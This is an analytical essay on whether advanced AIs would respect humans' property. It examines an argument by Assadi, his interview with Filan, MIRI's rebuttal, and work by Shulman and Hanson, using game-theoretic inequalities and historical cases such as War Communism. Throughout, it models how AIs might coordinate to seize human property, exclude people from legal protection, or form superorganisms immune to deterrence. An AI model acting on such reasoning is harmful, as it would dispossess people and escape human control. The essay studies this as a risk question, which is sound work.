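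They are probably right that the fighting is not enough to explain the collapse, but 1918 is an awkward year to rely on. It is the worst documented year of the period, and more than a fifth of its drop in measured income came from the disappearance of the imperial army, because the estimates count soldiers' services as output. War Communism in the usual sense began only in the middle of the year. By then, according to 1914-1918-online's *War Communism* (2014), the Bolsheviks had lost territory with two-fifths of the country's industrial resources in a peace treaty with Germany, and factories that had made weapons were slow to switch to other work.

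In the article, the historian Siobhan Peeling warns against blaming War Communism for everything that happened under it. Workers and even managers sometimes asked the state to take over factories that were already about to close for lack of supplies.

Other civil wars suggest how much damage is possible without such policies. Markevich and Harrison note that output fell by half in the Confederate states during the American Civil War and by more than a quarter in Spain between 1935 and 1938. Russia's output fell by 53 per cent between 1917 and 1921, about as much as the defeated Confederacy's, even though the Bolsheviks won.

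The effect of the blockade is harder still to isolate. Another article in 1914-1918-online describes "almost complete international isolation" by early 1918, which must have hurt factories that relied on foreign parts. But Russia had exported about a tenth of its 1913 grain harvest, and that grain could now stay in the country. The figures support the conclusion that the seizures did great harm after 1917, but not that they caused the whole collapse.

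Even if the seizures caused most of it, they mainly took from people who were still working. A peasant who expects the state to take whatever his family does not eat has no reason to grow more than the family eats, and many peasants behaved that way. The woman with the house and shares does no work, so robbing her can reduce output only by frightening somebody else. The Bolsheviks also took from idle owners, most clearly when they cancelled Russia's foreign debt, but they did so at the same time as everything else, so nobody can measure the separate effect of taking from idle owners.

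The recovery is more informative, because the economy revived without the former factory owners getting their property back. In March 1921 the government began to allow private trade and small private industry again, but it kept the large factories. National income rose from 38 per cent of its 1913 level in 1921 to 102 per cent in 1926/27, and large-scale industry from 16 to 101 per cent. Peace and idle capacity helped, but the revival came once peasants and traders could profit from their own work. This is bad for the woman, because it suggests that a society can rob one class of owners and still get everyone else to produce.

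The recovery was incomplete. Markevich and Harrison estimate that income per head in 1928 was still 3 per cent below its 1913 level and about a quarter below its pre-war trend. The peasants were also right to be afraid. At the end of the 1920s Stalin went back to force and collectivised their farms, so Assadi could fairly say that they had been next. But in the meantime they had returned to work despite what had happened to the factory owners.

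### The argument as an inequality

Assadi wrote no formula, but a reconstruction of his argument in symbols makes it easier to see what each part contributes. Suppose that a group of productive AIs is deciding whether to take everything that unproductive owners have. A member that cares only about its own wealth will vote against the plan if

*T* < *F* + *D* + *p* · *δ* · *q* · *W*.

The symbols have the following meanings:

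- *T* is what the member would gain from the taking.
- *F* is what the conflict would cost it.
- *D* is what it would lose because other agents, with less confidence in their property, work and invest less.
- *p* is the chance that it will one day become unproductive itself.
- *δ* is the discount factor, the value it now places on one unit of wealth at that later date.
- *q* is the precedent effect, here the rise in the chance that others will take all its property once it is unproductive.
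- *W* is its own wealth.

The last term is the member's own expected loss from the precedent. With *p* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.9, *q* = 0.1 and *W* = 20, it is 0.9. If *F* is 0.1 and *D* is 0.2, the right side is 1.2, which is more than the gain of 1, so the member votes against the plan. With *q* = 0.01 and *D* = 0.02, the right side falls to 0.21 and the member votes for the plan. The table adds three variations, with *T* = 1, *F* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.9 throughout. All the numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

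| Case | *p* | *q* | *D* | *W* | Right side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong precedent | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 20 | 1.2 | refrain |
| Weak precedent | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.21 | take |
| Weak precedent, much richer AI | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 200 | 1.02 | refrain |
| AI that owns nothing | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | take |
| AI that can never become unproductive | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.3 | take |

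The AI that owns nothing shows why Assadi's proposal depends on property for AIs. However frightening the precedent, it has no wealth to lose.

The much richer AI refrains even though the precedent is weak. If AIs grow ten times richer while the woman's estate stays the same size, the gain from robbing her becomes smaller relative to what they would risk. Being a negligible part of the economy might then make her safer. But if she owns something whose value rises with their wealth, such as land, *T* would also rise to 10, and the AI would take it.

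The inequality describes a joint decision. A thief acting alone would suffer only a tiny part of the damage to general confidence, so the main deterrent is *F*, the punishment that other owners impose. They will impose it only if they care enough about the woman's title, which depends on the same calculation about precedent.

Agents also have to foresee these costs. Assadi quotes Trotsky's recollection that Lenin expected socialism to make Russia the greatest state in the world within half a year. Lenin's private estimate of *D* was apparently below zero, so the real cost did not restrain him. Assadi's other historical example is the German pastor Martin Niemöller, who had supported Hitler and turned against the regime only when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, some of them in his own congregation. By the time he learned that persecution spreads, it was too late to prevent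 the earlier stages. AIs might well be better at predicting such things, but the argument works only if they can see the danger before the first seizure.

The argument is harder to make for an AI that has nothing to fear for itself. Filan imagined a world in which AIs that will never become obsolete do 60 per cent of the work and weaker AIs do the other 40 per cent. Assadi suggested that if the strong AIs robbed people, the weaker ones might fear for their own property and refuse to keep working for the same wages, in a kind of general strike. Such a refusal would increase *D* in the inequality.

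Filan answered that the strong AIs could also seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. This would make robbery more attractive than it is between human groups, since an army can't fill conquered land with copies of its soldiers. Assadi replied that computers are much easier to destroy than land, so AIs that saw an attack coming could wreck their own data centre and leave nothing to steal. He also thought that an efficient economy might always need small, cheap models for repetitive jobs, in which case the strong AIs would have to replace the ones they had robbed and killed. With *p* at zero, the strike and the sabotage together would have to raise *F* + *D* from 0.3 to more than 1.

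The weaker AIs might strike, but only if they see the robbery of idle people as a threat to themselves. The precedent effect therefore enters the calculation twice, through a member's fear for its own future and through the reactions of everybody it trades with. If *D* is proportional to *q*, as it is between the first two cases in the table, the AI with wealth of 20 refrains from the robbery only when *q* is above about 0.08.

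Whether the AI is deterred therefore depends mostly on *q*. In the first case, *q* accounts for 1.1 of the 1.2 units of loss that deter the AI. Without it, the AI would lose only 0.1 from conflict and gain 1. Neither Alaska nor War Communism provides a value for *q*, because Alaskans and Russian peasants were still working.

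## Whether today's productive agents expect to become unproductive

An AI has reason to fear the precedent of robbing idle owners only if it may become an idle owner itself. Assadi thinks most AIs will. In his interview with Filan, he described a future economy in which three kinds of AI work and people do not. A is the weakest kind, B is in the middle, and C is the best. If the AIs took everything people owned, he argued, the A kind would see that it was now the weakest group and could be robbed next.

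Filan thought the AIs could draw a clearer line by protecting everyone who produces something, however little. The A kind still does some useful work, so the others would want to keep it, and this rule would protect it. The rule would leave people with nothing, because they produce nothing.

Assadi answered that the A kind will not always be on the productive side of that line, because newer AIs will one day do all its jobs better. It will then have to live on its savings, as people do. He compared Filan's rule to the maxim "He who does not work, neither shall he eat", which is bad for anyone who plans to retire. Filan found this plausible, but pointed out that it assumes AI progress will continue after human labour has lost its value, and that the new AIs will differ enough from the old ones to replace them.

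Even if the A kind is sure to become idle, sparing people helps it only if B and C, which will run the economy by then, treat A according to how A treated people. If they would rob or spare A regardless, A might as well take what it can now. Economists have studied much the same problem with pensions.

### Why the young support the old

Samuelson (1958), in *An exact consumption-loan model of interest*, considered how people could provide for old age if nothing they saved would keep. The Economist (2017) illustrates his solution with people who live on cacao pods, which rot. The young share their fruit with the old and expect those born later to do the same for them. Banyár (2014), in *A modern nyugdíjrendszer kialakulásának két története*, recounts that Samuelson thought people in such an economy would need a social contract, because the market could not provide well for their old age.

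A selfish young person might still break the contract. Hammond (1975), in *Charity*, treated the situation as a game, and Rangel (2003), in *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods*, summarises and extends his result. Selfish generations can keep the transfers going if each supports the old only when the old supported their own parents. A young person who refuses to pay then saves money but gets no support in old age.

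In an example from Shubik's *Intergenerational Political Economy* (1980), each person lives for three periods and receives 3 units of food in middle age, but none in youth or old age, and the food cannot be stored. A person's welfare is the sum of the square roots of what they eat in each period, so a second unit in the same period adds less than the first. If every middle-aged person eats 1 unit and gives 1 each to their child and their parent, everybody's welfare is 3. Someone who breaks this chain by eating all 3 units in middle age gets 1 from youth, √3 from middle age and 0 from old age, or about 2.73 in total, which is less than they would get by sharing.

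This works only because the next generation takes past conduct into account. When Shubik had people respond only to their present situation, each middle-aged person ate everything and got a welfare of √3, about 1.73.

The same logic applies to firms and other organisations that outlive their members. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argued that people with finite careers will cooperate more in an organisation that never ends than a one-off model would predict. Nobody can give members a reason to cooperate in their last period, but younger members have one because they want the benefits of membership later.

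### Sparing the idle instead of feeding them

Idle AIs would own durable property, so the next generation would not have to support them, only refrain from robbing them. Suppose that each kind of AI works for one period and then becomes an idle owner, and that the kind currently working could always seize the idle kind's property. Suppose also that every kind spares idle owners who spared their own predecessors and robs those who did not, but does not punish owners for having robbed a robber.

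Say that people own 100 units. If the A kind seized this, the fighting would destroy a fifth of it, leaving A with a gain of 80. A expects to own 120 units itself once it is idle, and B will take all of it if A has robbed people. If A values a unit at that later date at 0.9 of a unit now, it would lose 108 to gain 80, so it spares people. B then faces the same choice about A. In general, a generation that is certain to follow the rule's logic spares its predecessor when

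*p* · *δ* · *W* > *k* · *E*.

Here *E* is the idle estate, *k* is the share of it that survives a seizure, *W* is what the working kind will own later, *δ* is the working kind's discount factor and *p* is the chance that it will become idle. This is the earlier inequality with the precedent effect *q* set to its maximum of 1 and the other costs left out.

In this example, A does better by not seizing people's property because estates grow and seizures destroy some of what they take. If estates stayed at 100 and seizures destroyed nothing, A would gain 100 now and later lose 100, a loss it values at only 90 now. It would then prefer to rob people, even though it would later lose its own estate.

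The length of the wait matters even more. A discount factor of 0.9 is roughly right for an AI that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and expects to be obsolete in two years. If it expects to work for forty years, the future 120 units are worth only about 17 to it today, so it will take the 80. Fast progress brings obsolescence closer, which makes people safer, at least in this respect.

Idle AIs also differ from Samuelson's old people in that they need not die. A late generation might therefore be able to rob every group that had stopped working, including people, the A kind and the B kind. The table gives the smallest *p* at which a generation would choose not to rob them, with *k* = 0.8 and *δ* = 0.9. It assumes that idle owners live on their returns, so their estates stay the same size.

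| Wealth of each generation compared with the one before | Only the previous generation is idle | All earlier generations are still alive and idle |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.74 | it never holds back |
| 2 times | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 3 times | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 10 times | 0.09 | 0.10 |

If each generation is only a little richer than the last, the idle will eventually own so much more than the working generation that even AIs certain to become idle will gain by robbing them. If each generation is ten times richer than the last, the idle own comparatively little, and a 10 per cent chance of becoming idle is enough to deter working AIs from robbing them.

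The rule also requires long memories. If C sees that B robbed A, C has to know whether A had robbed people first, because then B's act would be a punishment rather than an offence. Rangel cites a proof by Venkataraman Bhaskar that, if nobody acts at random, cooperation in this type of game cannot last when each generation sees only what a limited number of its predecessors did. Good public records would help, and AIs might well keep better ones than people do.

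A generation might also try to rob its predecessors and then propose that the rule start with itself. If A robbed people and B agreed to a fresh start, A would keep what it stole and still be protected. But B would have little reason to agree, since B could take A's estate as a lawful punishment and still expect C to spare B.

Each generation here acts as a single agent, as in Shubik's examples, but Shubik warned that the number of people in a generation might affect stability. A generation of AIs might contain millions of separate owners. If later AIs punished all of them for a robbery, a single thief would bear only a tiny part of the punishment, so the records would also have to show who committed the robbery.

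Even under favourable conditions, mutual protection is only one possible outcome. Rangel's model also has an equilibrium in which nobody supports anybody, because each generation expects nothing from the next. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved that overlapping generations can come close to any mutually beneficial outcome if they live and overlap for long enough, but the proof doesn't establish which outcome they will reach. Assadi has to rely on existing property law as the focal point that settles this.

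### If one generation is the last

Samuelson's scheme works only because "new generations are always coming along", as The Economist quotes him. Suppose everyone knows that C is the last kind of AI, because nothing better is possible. C will never become unproductive, so it loses nothing by robbing B. B foresees that it will lose its property however it behaves, so it robs A while it can. A foresees being robbed by B, so it robs people. The arrangement therefore breaks down at the first step, even if C is a long way off.

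An uncertain end is less damaging. Suppose again that A could gain 80 now by robbing people and would own 120 later. If progress stops with A, it remains productive and keeps its estate whether or not it has robbed anyone, so the rule penalises it only if a successor arrives. A holds back as long as it thinks the chance of a successor is above about 0.74. At 0.9 its expected loss is about 97, which is more than the 80 it would gain, but at 0.7 the loss is only about 76. Finance Train's *Overlapping Generations Models of the Economy*, a summary of a lecture, claims that for state pensions to work, people must believe there is "some possibility that the world will last forever". In this example, a slight possibility of a successor would not be enough to deter A.

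Uncertainty also protects people only while it lasts. If each kind has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another, A can expect about nine more kinds after it. Once one of them learns it is the last, it has no successors to fear and could rob every idle owner still alive, including people.

In the interview, Filan thought it plausible that progress would continue long after human labour became obsolete, but he could also imagine AIs eventually finding every improvement they could get out of each atom of matter. Assadi replied that this was very far away, and that much of the past century's growth came from things such as better ways to manage large companies, which might keep changing after the physical sciences were finished.

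Assadi added that changes in fashion alone could make AIs obsolete. When he was 12, children wore Silly Bandz, rubber bands in the shape of animals. If a fad for slap bracelets replaced them, the AIs that were best at making Silly Bandz might lose their jobs to AIs that were better at making slap bracelets. He called his argument about social change very speculative, and its weakest point is that a capable AI could presumably learn to make slap bracelets. Changing fashions could leave it permanently idle only if teaching it a new trade cost more than building a new AI to do the work.

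### Upgrades and retirement

An AI that can always learn the new trade, or buy the newest models' improvements, would never have to be idle, so its *p* would be close to zero even if progress never stopped. Assadi replied by asking why people could not also be upgraded continuously and so keep their place in the economy.

Filan thought that software would be much easier to improve than brains, because engineers can record what data an AI learned from and how fast it learned, and can inspect all its artificial neurons. Assadi agreed that researchers understand AIs better than neuroscientists understand people, but pointed out that an emulation of a human brain would also be software. Filan accepted that an emulation would count as human, but answered that designers could build an AI from the start to be easy to upgrade, whereas an emulation would copy a brain, which didn't evolve to be upgraded.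 He called this very speculative, since AI systems have so far tended to become bigger and more confusing.

Assadi's reply would help people who are willing and able to change that much, because they would keep earning wages and would no longer be less productive agents. It would not help the woman with the house and shares if she refuses the upgrade or cannot afford it. Her worst case is the one Filan thought likely, in which AIs can stay up to date and she can't. She would then be idle, while none of the AIs would expect to become idle themselves.

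An AI might not even need an upgrade. Assadi's paperclip maximiser wants paperclips and need not care whether it makes them itself. When newer models overtake it, it could pay for a new AI with the same goal and hand over everything it owns. Its wealth would then always belong to a productive agent. This works only if it can reliably give another AI its goal. If it can't, it has as much reason as people do to want its property to stay secure after it becomes unproductive.

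Assadi also suggested that AIs might want to work for a while, then retire and enjoy their wealth. That would solve the problem of the last generation. Even if C were the best possible AI, newer copies of C would replace older ones as they retired, so every worker would expect to be idle one day.

Filan objected that anyone who builds an AI to work would prefer one that doesn't want to stop. He thought people retire mainly because they get old and become worse at their jobs. Assadi agreed that, other things being equal, makers would prefer AIs that don't want to retire, but he noted that the prospect of retirement can make people work harder, as it does for some start-up founders who work hard for ten years so that they can then sail round the world on a yacht. He said he had no idea whether AIs would want to retire and did not base his argument on it.

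A company that owned a share of an AI's wages, as Assadi proposes, would have a particular reason to prevent the AI from retiring, because its income from those wages would end. It might accept retirement if the prospect made the AI work harder beforehand, and that extra effort were worth more than the lost years of work. But it could also try to train an AI that works hard without being promised retirement.

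### Paying the next generation to be loyal

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposed strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, which would let older generations save for their later years and "cheaply pay younger generations to preserve old loyalties". Chalmers's ideal was an AI that people could prove would always have benign values and pass them on to any AI it created. Hanson thought that even attempting such a proof would require strict controls over everyone, and that paying for specific loyalties would be easier and safer.

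In Rangel's analysis, even selfish children would compensate their parents for what the parents had spent on them if they could sign binding contracts with each other. But children cannot sign such contracts, and nobody can take back what they received once they have grown up. An AI could sign on its first day of work, but younger AIs may control the courts by the time the older party is weak.

Payment alone would probably not secure their loyalty. Suppose the woman has an estate of 100 units that earns 5 a year, of which she needs 2 to live. She can offer an AI up to 3 a year to protect her. At a 5 per cent discount rate, 3 units a year for ever are worth 60 now. An AI that could seize the estate and keep 80 units of it would gain more by breaking the contract.

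Hanson therefore relied on the wider consequences of a breach. He argued that if courts enforced these contracts simply and consistently for everyone, the practice would become so entrenched that later generations would hesitate to violate it, for fear that contract enforcement in general would break down. Even the last generation would then have a reason to honour the contracts. A C-type AI that will never be idle still has to borrow, hire and sell, so it would lose by robbing the woman if its trading partners concluded that their own contracts were also unsafe.

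## Whether the productive can exclude the rest without weakening their own rights

Those trading partners might not draw that conclusion. They could treat contracts with people separately from contracts among AIs, so that breaking one kind is little evidence about the other. This is a stronger objection than Filan's proposal to protect everyone who still produces something, because an AI that newer models overtake may stop being a producer but will still be an AI. If everyone protected the property of AIs but not of people, AIs could rob people now, become idle later and still keep their property.

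### A hen's eggs and a city owned by mice

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this objection in September 2025 in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI is a Californian organisation that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone.

MIRI imagines two AIs agreeing that neither will take the other's things without first negotiating a trade. It sees no reason why they should extend the agreement to people, who could not resist them much. MIRI also thinks robbing people would be unlikely to make an AI look like a thief, because nobody considers a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn.

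The hen example shows that a precedent frightens only those who think they resemble the victim, so the precedent effect *q* in the earlier inequality could be close to zero even if every AI were certain to become idle. But the man owns the hen, and the law never gave her the eggs. She has no contracts or debts, so nobody else's claim depends on hers. The woman's house, by contrast, may be worth 100 units and carry a mortgage of 60 from an AI lender. Anyone who seized the house and ignored the debt would also rob the lender. The takers could honour the mortgage and keep the other 40, but they would first have to work out which claims on human property belonged to AIs. A closer comparison is a man who takes eggs from a neighbour too ill to work. People would call him a thief, though partly because the neighbour is one of them.

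MIRI's other example is a city where real mice legally own most of the property and make the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it. The human residents have to obey. MIRI predicts that the humans would end up with almost all the power. The arrangement is so plainly unstable that one can predict this without knowing when the revolution would happen.

A title is worth little if its holder can't notice a breach, complain about it or get anyone to act. But the mice also govern the city and own most of it, so the residents have a great deal to gain by overthrowing them, and no resident's own deed depends on the mice's deeds being respected. The woman governs nobody and needs only 2 units a year. She is more like mice who own one shed among ten million buildings, with a deed in the same register as everyone else's. The residents might leave the shed alone for a very long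 time, or they might knock it down the first time they needed the ground, without anyone fearing for their own house.

### Three narrower rules

One of the three rival rules Assadi considers would give all property to a single superintelligent agent. MIRI thinks this outcome is plausible, because one AI might make a breakthrough and use its head start to control the world. MIRI counts any number of copies as one AI if they do not seriously compete. The likelihood of such an agent depends mostly on how suddenly advanced AI arrives.

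Another rule would protect only agents with superhuman skill at coordination, who could act together against everyone else, including less skilled AIs. Assadi thinks this rule would be hard to use if there were many kinds of AI with different levels of skill, because they would have to agree where to draw the line, and those just above it would have reason to worry.

The simplest way to exclude people would be a rule that protects only AIs. Assadi asks why the world would divide between people and AIs, rather than into mixed coalitions of both or, later, rival coalitions of AIs. He points out that most natural divisions between groups do not lead to war, and that most wars do not end in extermination. He thinks people would make a division between people and AIs more likely by denying AIs rights. Slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres of free people, as in 1804, when Haiti's ruler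 Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of all the French there.

This helps to explain why AIs might not form an army against humanity, but it gives less reason to expect courts to protect human property. AIs that compete fiercely with each other could still all prefer a rule under which human titles lapse, and they could usually tell easily who was human. Emulations would make that harder, because an em is software but may also be a copy of somebody who owned a house. Without many ems, Assadi's argument depends on AIs fearing that whoever strips one group of its property rights will later do the same to another.

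### What the AIs would have to agree on

In the earlier game, two AI owners each got 10 if both upheld every title and 11 − *x* if both upheld only the titles of producers. The same payoffs can describe a rule that protects only AIs, where *x* is now what each expects to lose if the others later narrow the rule further. Both gain by switching when *x* is below 1, so the AIs can benefit without perfect coordination if they can switch together and trust each other enough afterwards.

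Private information or an inability to commit can prevent a bargain even between fully rational parties, as Assadi explained in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, an earlier paper that draws on the political scientist James Fearon's work on war.

Private information is knowledge that one party has and cannot safely or believably share. Suppose two AIs both want 100 units of land taken from people, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting over it. If they agree that the stronger AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it can expect a net gain of 50 units from a fight and the weaker AI can expect 30. Any division that gives the stronger AI between 50 and 70 units is then better for both than fighting. But if each has secret weapons and puts its own chance of winning at 70 per cent, each expects a net gain of 60 units from a fight. No peaceful division can satisfy both, because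 that would take 120 units and there are only 100.

A bargain can fail even when nobody has secrets, because the parties cannot commit to keeping it. Suppose the AIs divide the land 60 to 40. The stronger one is now even stronger, and it may use its new land to demand the other 40. A weaker AI that foresees this may refuse to join the robbery.

MIRI answers that AIs may be able to inspect each other's minds, so an AI would not have to guess whether another planned to rob it. This would be particularly bad for the woman, because other AIs would no longer learn much from an AI's treatment of her that they could not find out directly. Assadi says the logic of property will keep constraining AIs if they still predict each other's behaviour from past behaviour. Reliable inspection would remove much of the need to do so.

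Assadi doubts that inspection would be so reliable. He argues that neural networks are opaque even to themselves and are more like brains than like software whose behaviour can be proved. MIRI replies that AIs might redesign themselves so that others could read them, and Assadi's earlier paper allows for this in a footnote. But even a perfect inspection would reveal only what an AI intends at the time. It would do less to bind the AI to those intentions, because even an honest AI may later learn new things, receive an upgrade or hand its business to a successor.

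Revealing too much can also be dangerous. In Assadi's example, the United States might find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack without making them easier to destroy. Cryptographic techniques might one day let a party prove one fact while hiding the rest.

Assadi discussed a related method, simulation, in the interview with Filan. He said that before starting a business with somebody, he would be very interested in simulating that person in a thousand situations to check for fraud. He thought people could take part in this kind of coordination, because others could emulate their brains or train a model on their data. But this would help AIs to trust the woman, and she needs to know whether she can trust them. MIRI likewise argues that if an AI offered to build a new mind that both sides could trust, people probably couldn't tell an honest design from one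 that would cheat them.

MIRI also suggests that AIs might fuse their minds to avoid the losses from competing. Assadi could not see the point. The nearest existing technique averages the parameters of two neural networks of the same dimensions, and he did not think anybody used it in a commercial product. A true merger would solve the commitment problem, because no separate parties would remain to break the deal. But the AIs would first have to agree on how much weight to give each one's goals, and that negotiation could also fail because each AI keeps secrets about its own strength.

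Alternatively, AIs could jointly build a machine to enforce their agreement, which Assadi calls a treaty bot. But one side could hide a flaw in it. The Underhanded C Contest invites programmers to write harmful code that looks innocent to expert judges. In 2015 the task was a program for inspecting nuclear warheads before their destruction. The winning entry changed how many bytes of a measurement the program analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead and a country could get credit for destroying weapons it still had. Assadi reports that the researcher Lennart Heim said the trick might have failed in a programming language that allows formal proofs of what code does, although the two sides could still misunderstand what they had proved.

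AIs would presumably read code much better than those judges, but they would also be better at hiding things in it. The least capable AIs might be no better than people at checking a treaty bot that the most capable ones had designed, and would then have good reason to fear an agreement that only others could verify.

Assadi's paper also mentions a much older device, in which countries that sign an environmental treaty could deposit large sums in advance and lose them if they cheat. AIs could enforce almost any agreement this way, but only if they trusted whoever held the deposits, so the method would make them rely more on secure property.

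Assadi argues that these difficulties make it unlikely that all coordination problems will disappear. But his conclusion needs a stronger claim, because imperfect methods may be enough to let AIs exclude people. If inspection, deposits and treaty bots together reduced *x* from 3 to 0.5, each AI would get 10.5 under the narrower rule instead of 10, and the AIs could agree to exclude people while still disagreeing about much else.

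### Workers who are all the same person

Emulations might avoid many of these problems, because a group of them can start out with exactly the same loyalties. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) used the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

To build one, somebody would save an em's state and test copies of it through psychological examinations, staged situations and direct observation of the software. The owner could then run billions of copies of a version that passed. Experience might change a copy's loyalties, so each would work for a short time, then consent to be deleted and replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state. Shulman thought some people would accept this because they would regard being replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an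 evening out. He also cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

Members of such a group would have little need for property rights against each other. Shulman also expected them to be more productive than self-concerned ems. The group could save a worker's state at peak concentration and run a new copy from it for every short job. In a Malthusian economy, even a modest productivity advantage could let the group outbid its rivals for computers.

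Two superorganisms that distrusted each other could enforce a treaty. Joint teams of copies from both sides would inspect each side's territory from inside a protected program. The teams could send only short, public messages, and they would be regularly reset to a saved state so that they couldn't take secrets back to their own side. Shulman thought scaling this up could unite many superorganisms into a singleton.

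Superorganisms would also be harder to deter. Shulman imagined a power that could destroy its rival in a surprise attack but would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants in retaliation. Self-concerned individuals would see this loss as a disaster, but a superorganism that deletes and replaces its members every day would see it as routine, as long as it could rebuild the hardware. Human resistance might therefore do little to deter it.

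In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that sharing values is hard on a large scale. Species and human organisations often achieve strong loyalty in small units, such as a team or a firm, but much less across a nation. As parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may drift apart. Replacing every worker with the same saved copy would prevent this drift but discard much of what the workers had learned. A single em chosen for its skill at the average task may also be much worse at each task than a specialist.

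He thought ems could get most of the benefits more easily through property, contracts and trade. An em could agree before its creation that it would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for itself. Ems would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from copies of other people, and once a system of rights existed, extending it to copies of the same person would take little extra effort. He concluded that there was "no coordinate-by-values free lunch" and that em organisations might at most be somewhat larger than human ones.

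Hanson's reply to Shulman is persuasive about the world as a whole, since the need for specialists gives ems a reason to differ from one another, but it is less persuasive about people. Hanson said that extending property rights to a few more holders would be cheap, but he meant the cost of running the system. Extending them to people would also mean leaving people's land and shares alone, and his reply did not discuss why ems would accept that. Even moderately large superorganisms might make exclusion easier by reducing the number of pairs that may need to trust each other, from 499,500 among a thousand owners to 45 among ten large groups.

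A singleton would not necessarily be hostile. Shulman noted that the same inspectors could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent tyranny, and he suggested choosing and testing the earliest ems for benevolence.

### Ants and an ice-cream seller

People who doubt that AIs would bargain with humans often say that humans do not trade with ants. Grace (2023) took the comparison literally and asked why not. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. She guessed that they would work for $5 and could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for that price, while human cleaners cost about $35 an hour. Ants could also clear pipes, mend cracks and chase other insects off crops.

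Grace concluded that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. People can't tell ants what they want done or that they would give something in return, and an ant may lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. Very simple messages would be enough to start trading. If ants understood that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. She thought the comparison of people to ants fails in the most important respect, because AIs will be able to talk to people.

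She conceded that the comparison with ants also breaks down in a less comforting way, because ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AIs may eventually be better than people at everything. The woman with the house and shares is already in that position, so a job offer is no use to her. Communication helps her in another way, because she can state what she owns, sign a contract and complain if somebody breaks it.

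Filan suspected that this would not impress a far more capable AI, which might see joint-stock companies as primitive and find people as tiresome to deal with as people find ants. Assadi answered with the example of a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man almost certainly doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure or its warehouse-tracking software, and might not even after ten years of lessons, but Amazon still doesn't take his ice cream. Assadi concluded that agents can share the forms of coordination that both understand, provided that they "both originated in the same system of property rights".

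The ice-cream seller's safety depends heavily on this condition. Amazon does not control the police and courts that protect him, and most of the people who run them have more in common with him than with a large company. He also still has something to sell. In the woman's world, AIs may run the police and courts. Still, the example shows that a huge difference in sophistication is not enough to cause robbery, which counts against any argument based on intelligence alone.

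Pigs pose a harder problem for Assadi than ants do. Filan pointed out that pigs seem to understand something like "don't kill me", and people kill them anyway. Assadi replied that animals do not respect such a rule themselves. Filan thought this was the wrong kind of reciprocity, because in Assadi's own argument the strong spare the weak out of fear of somebody stronger. By that reasoning, people ought to spare pigs for fear of how AIs will treat people.

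Assadi said that most people have never thought about such a future, whereas AIs will know that successors are coming. But Filan's impression was that most people who work on AI risk, and so have thought about it, are not vegetarians. This is weak evidence, since they may doubt that a future AI would care how anyone had treated pigs. Still, it suggests that foreseeing a stronger successor does little to change behaviour unless there is a clear reason to expect the successor to follow one's example.

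Filan also argued that language had been an enormous leap in coordination and that it would be a strange coincidence if humans had already made every such leap. For the same reason, he thought it very unlikely that only one remained, which supports Assadi's argument, because AIs that had made the next leap would have to worry about those that made the one after it. But this gives them a reason to be careful only if they see themselves as the next ice-cream seller, rather than seeing people as pigs and themselves as people.

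### Gradual or sudden arrival

Which of these an AI sees may depend on how it entered the economy. Assadi expects AIs to work alongside people for a long time because of the pattern of their abilities. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. So do AI models, but the correlations are not the same. In January 2026 he wrote that the most advanced models beat almost all employees of leading technology companies at competitive programming but still struggled to book flights. Particular gaps like this may close quickly, but his argument holds only if enough of them remain that AIs work with people for years before they can do without them.

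During those years, people and AIs would come to hold shares in the same companies, lend to each other and sign long contracts under the same law. A robber would then find that other agents had claims on the woman's property, such as the mortgage on her house. If a powerful society of AIs appeared suddenly, few such claims would exist and the line between AIs and people would be easy to see. Assadi thinks robbery is more likely in that case, partly because the most extreme expropriations in history followed conquests by peoples who shared no legal system with their victims.

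The fastest route to a sudden arrival would be an explosion driven by software alone. In Davidson and Eth's model, *r* is the number of software doublings per doubling of total research, not the return on the woman's wealth.

Suppose the world has done 100 units of AI research, and AIs on a fixed stock of chips do 10 more each year. The total doubles after ten years. If *r* is 1, software has become twice as efficient, so the same chips now do 20 units a year. The next doubling needs 200 units and again takes ten years. If *r* is 2, efficiency has quadrupled, so the chips do 40 units a year and the next doubling takes five years. The table continues the example, assuming for simplicity that the AIs upgrade only after each doubling.

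| *r* | First doubling of total research | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 years | 14 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 10 years | 5 years | 2.5 years |

Measuring *r* is difficult because few fields keep good records of research effort. Assadi most trusts the estimate from the chess program Stockfish, where analysts could count the changes its developers accepted over time. It is also the lowest estimate for software. The other software estimates relied on rough substitutes, such as the number of computer science degrees awarded in Britain. Outside software, *r* is usually below 1 where records are good, as with soybean yields, but estimates for semiconductors range from 2.5 to 5. Assadi's figure of 5 to 10 per cent for an explosion is therefore based on little data.

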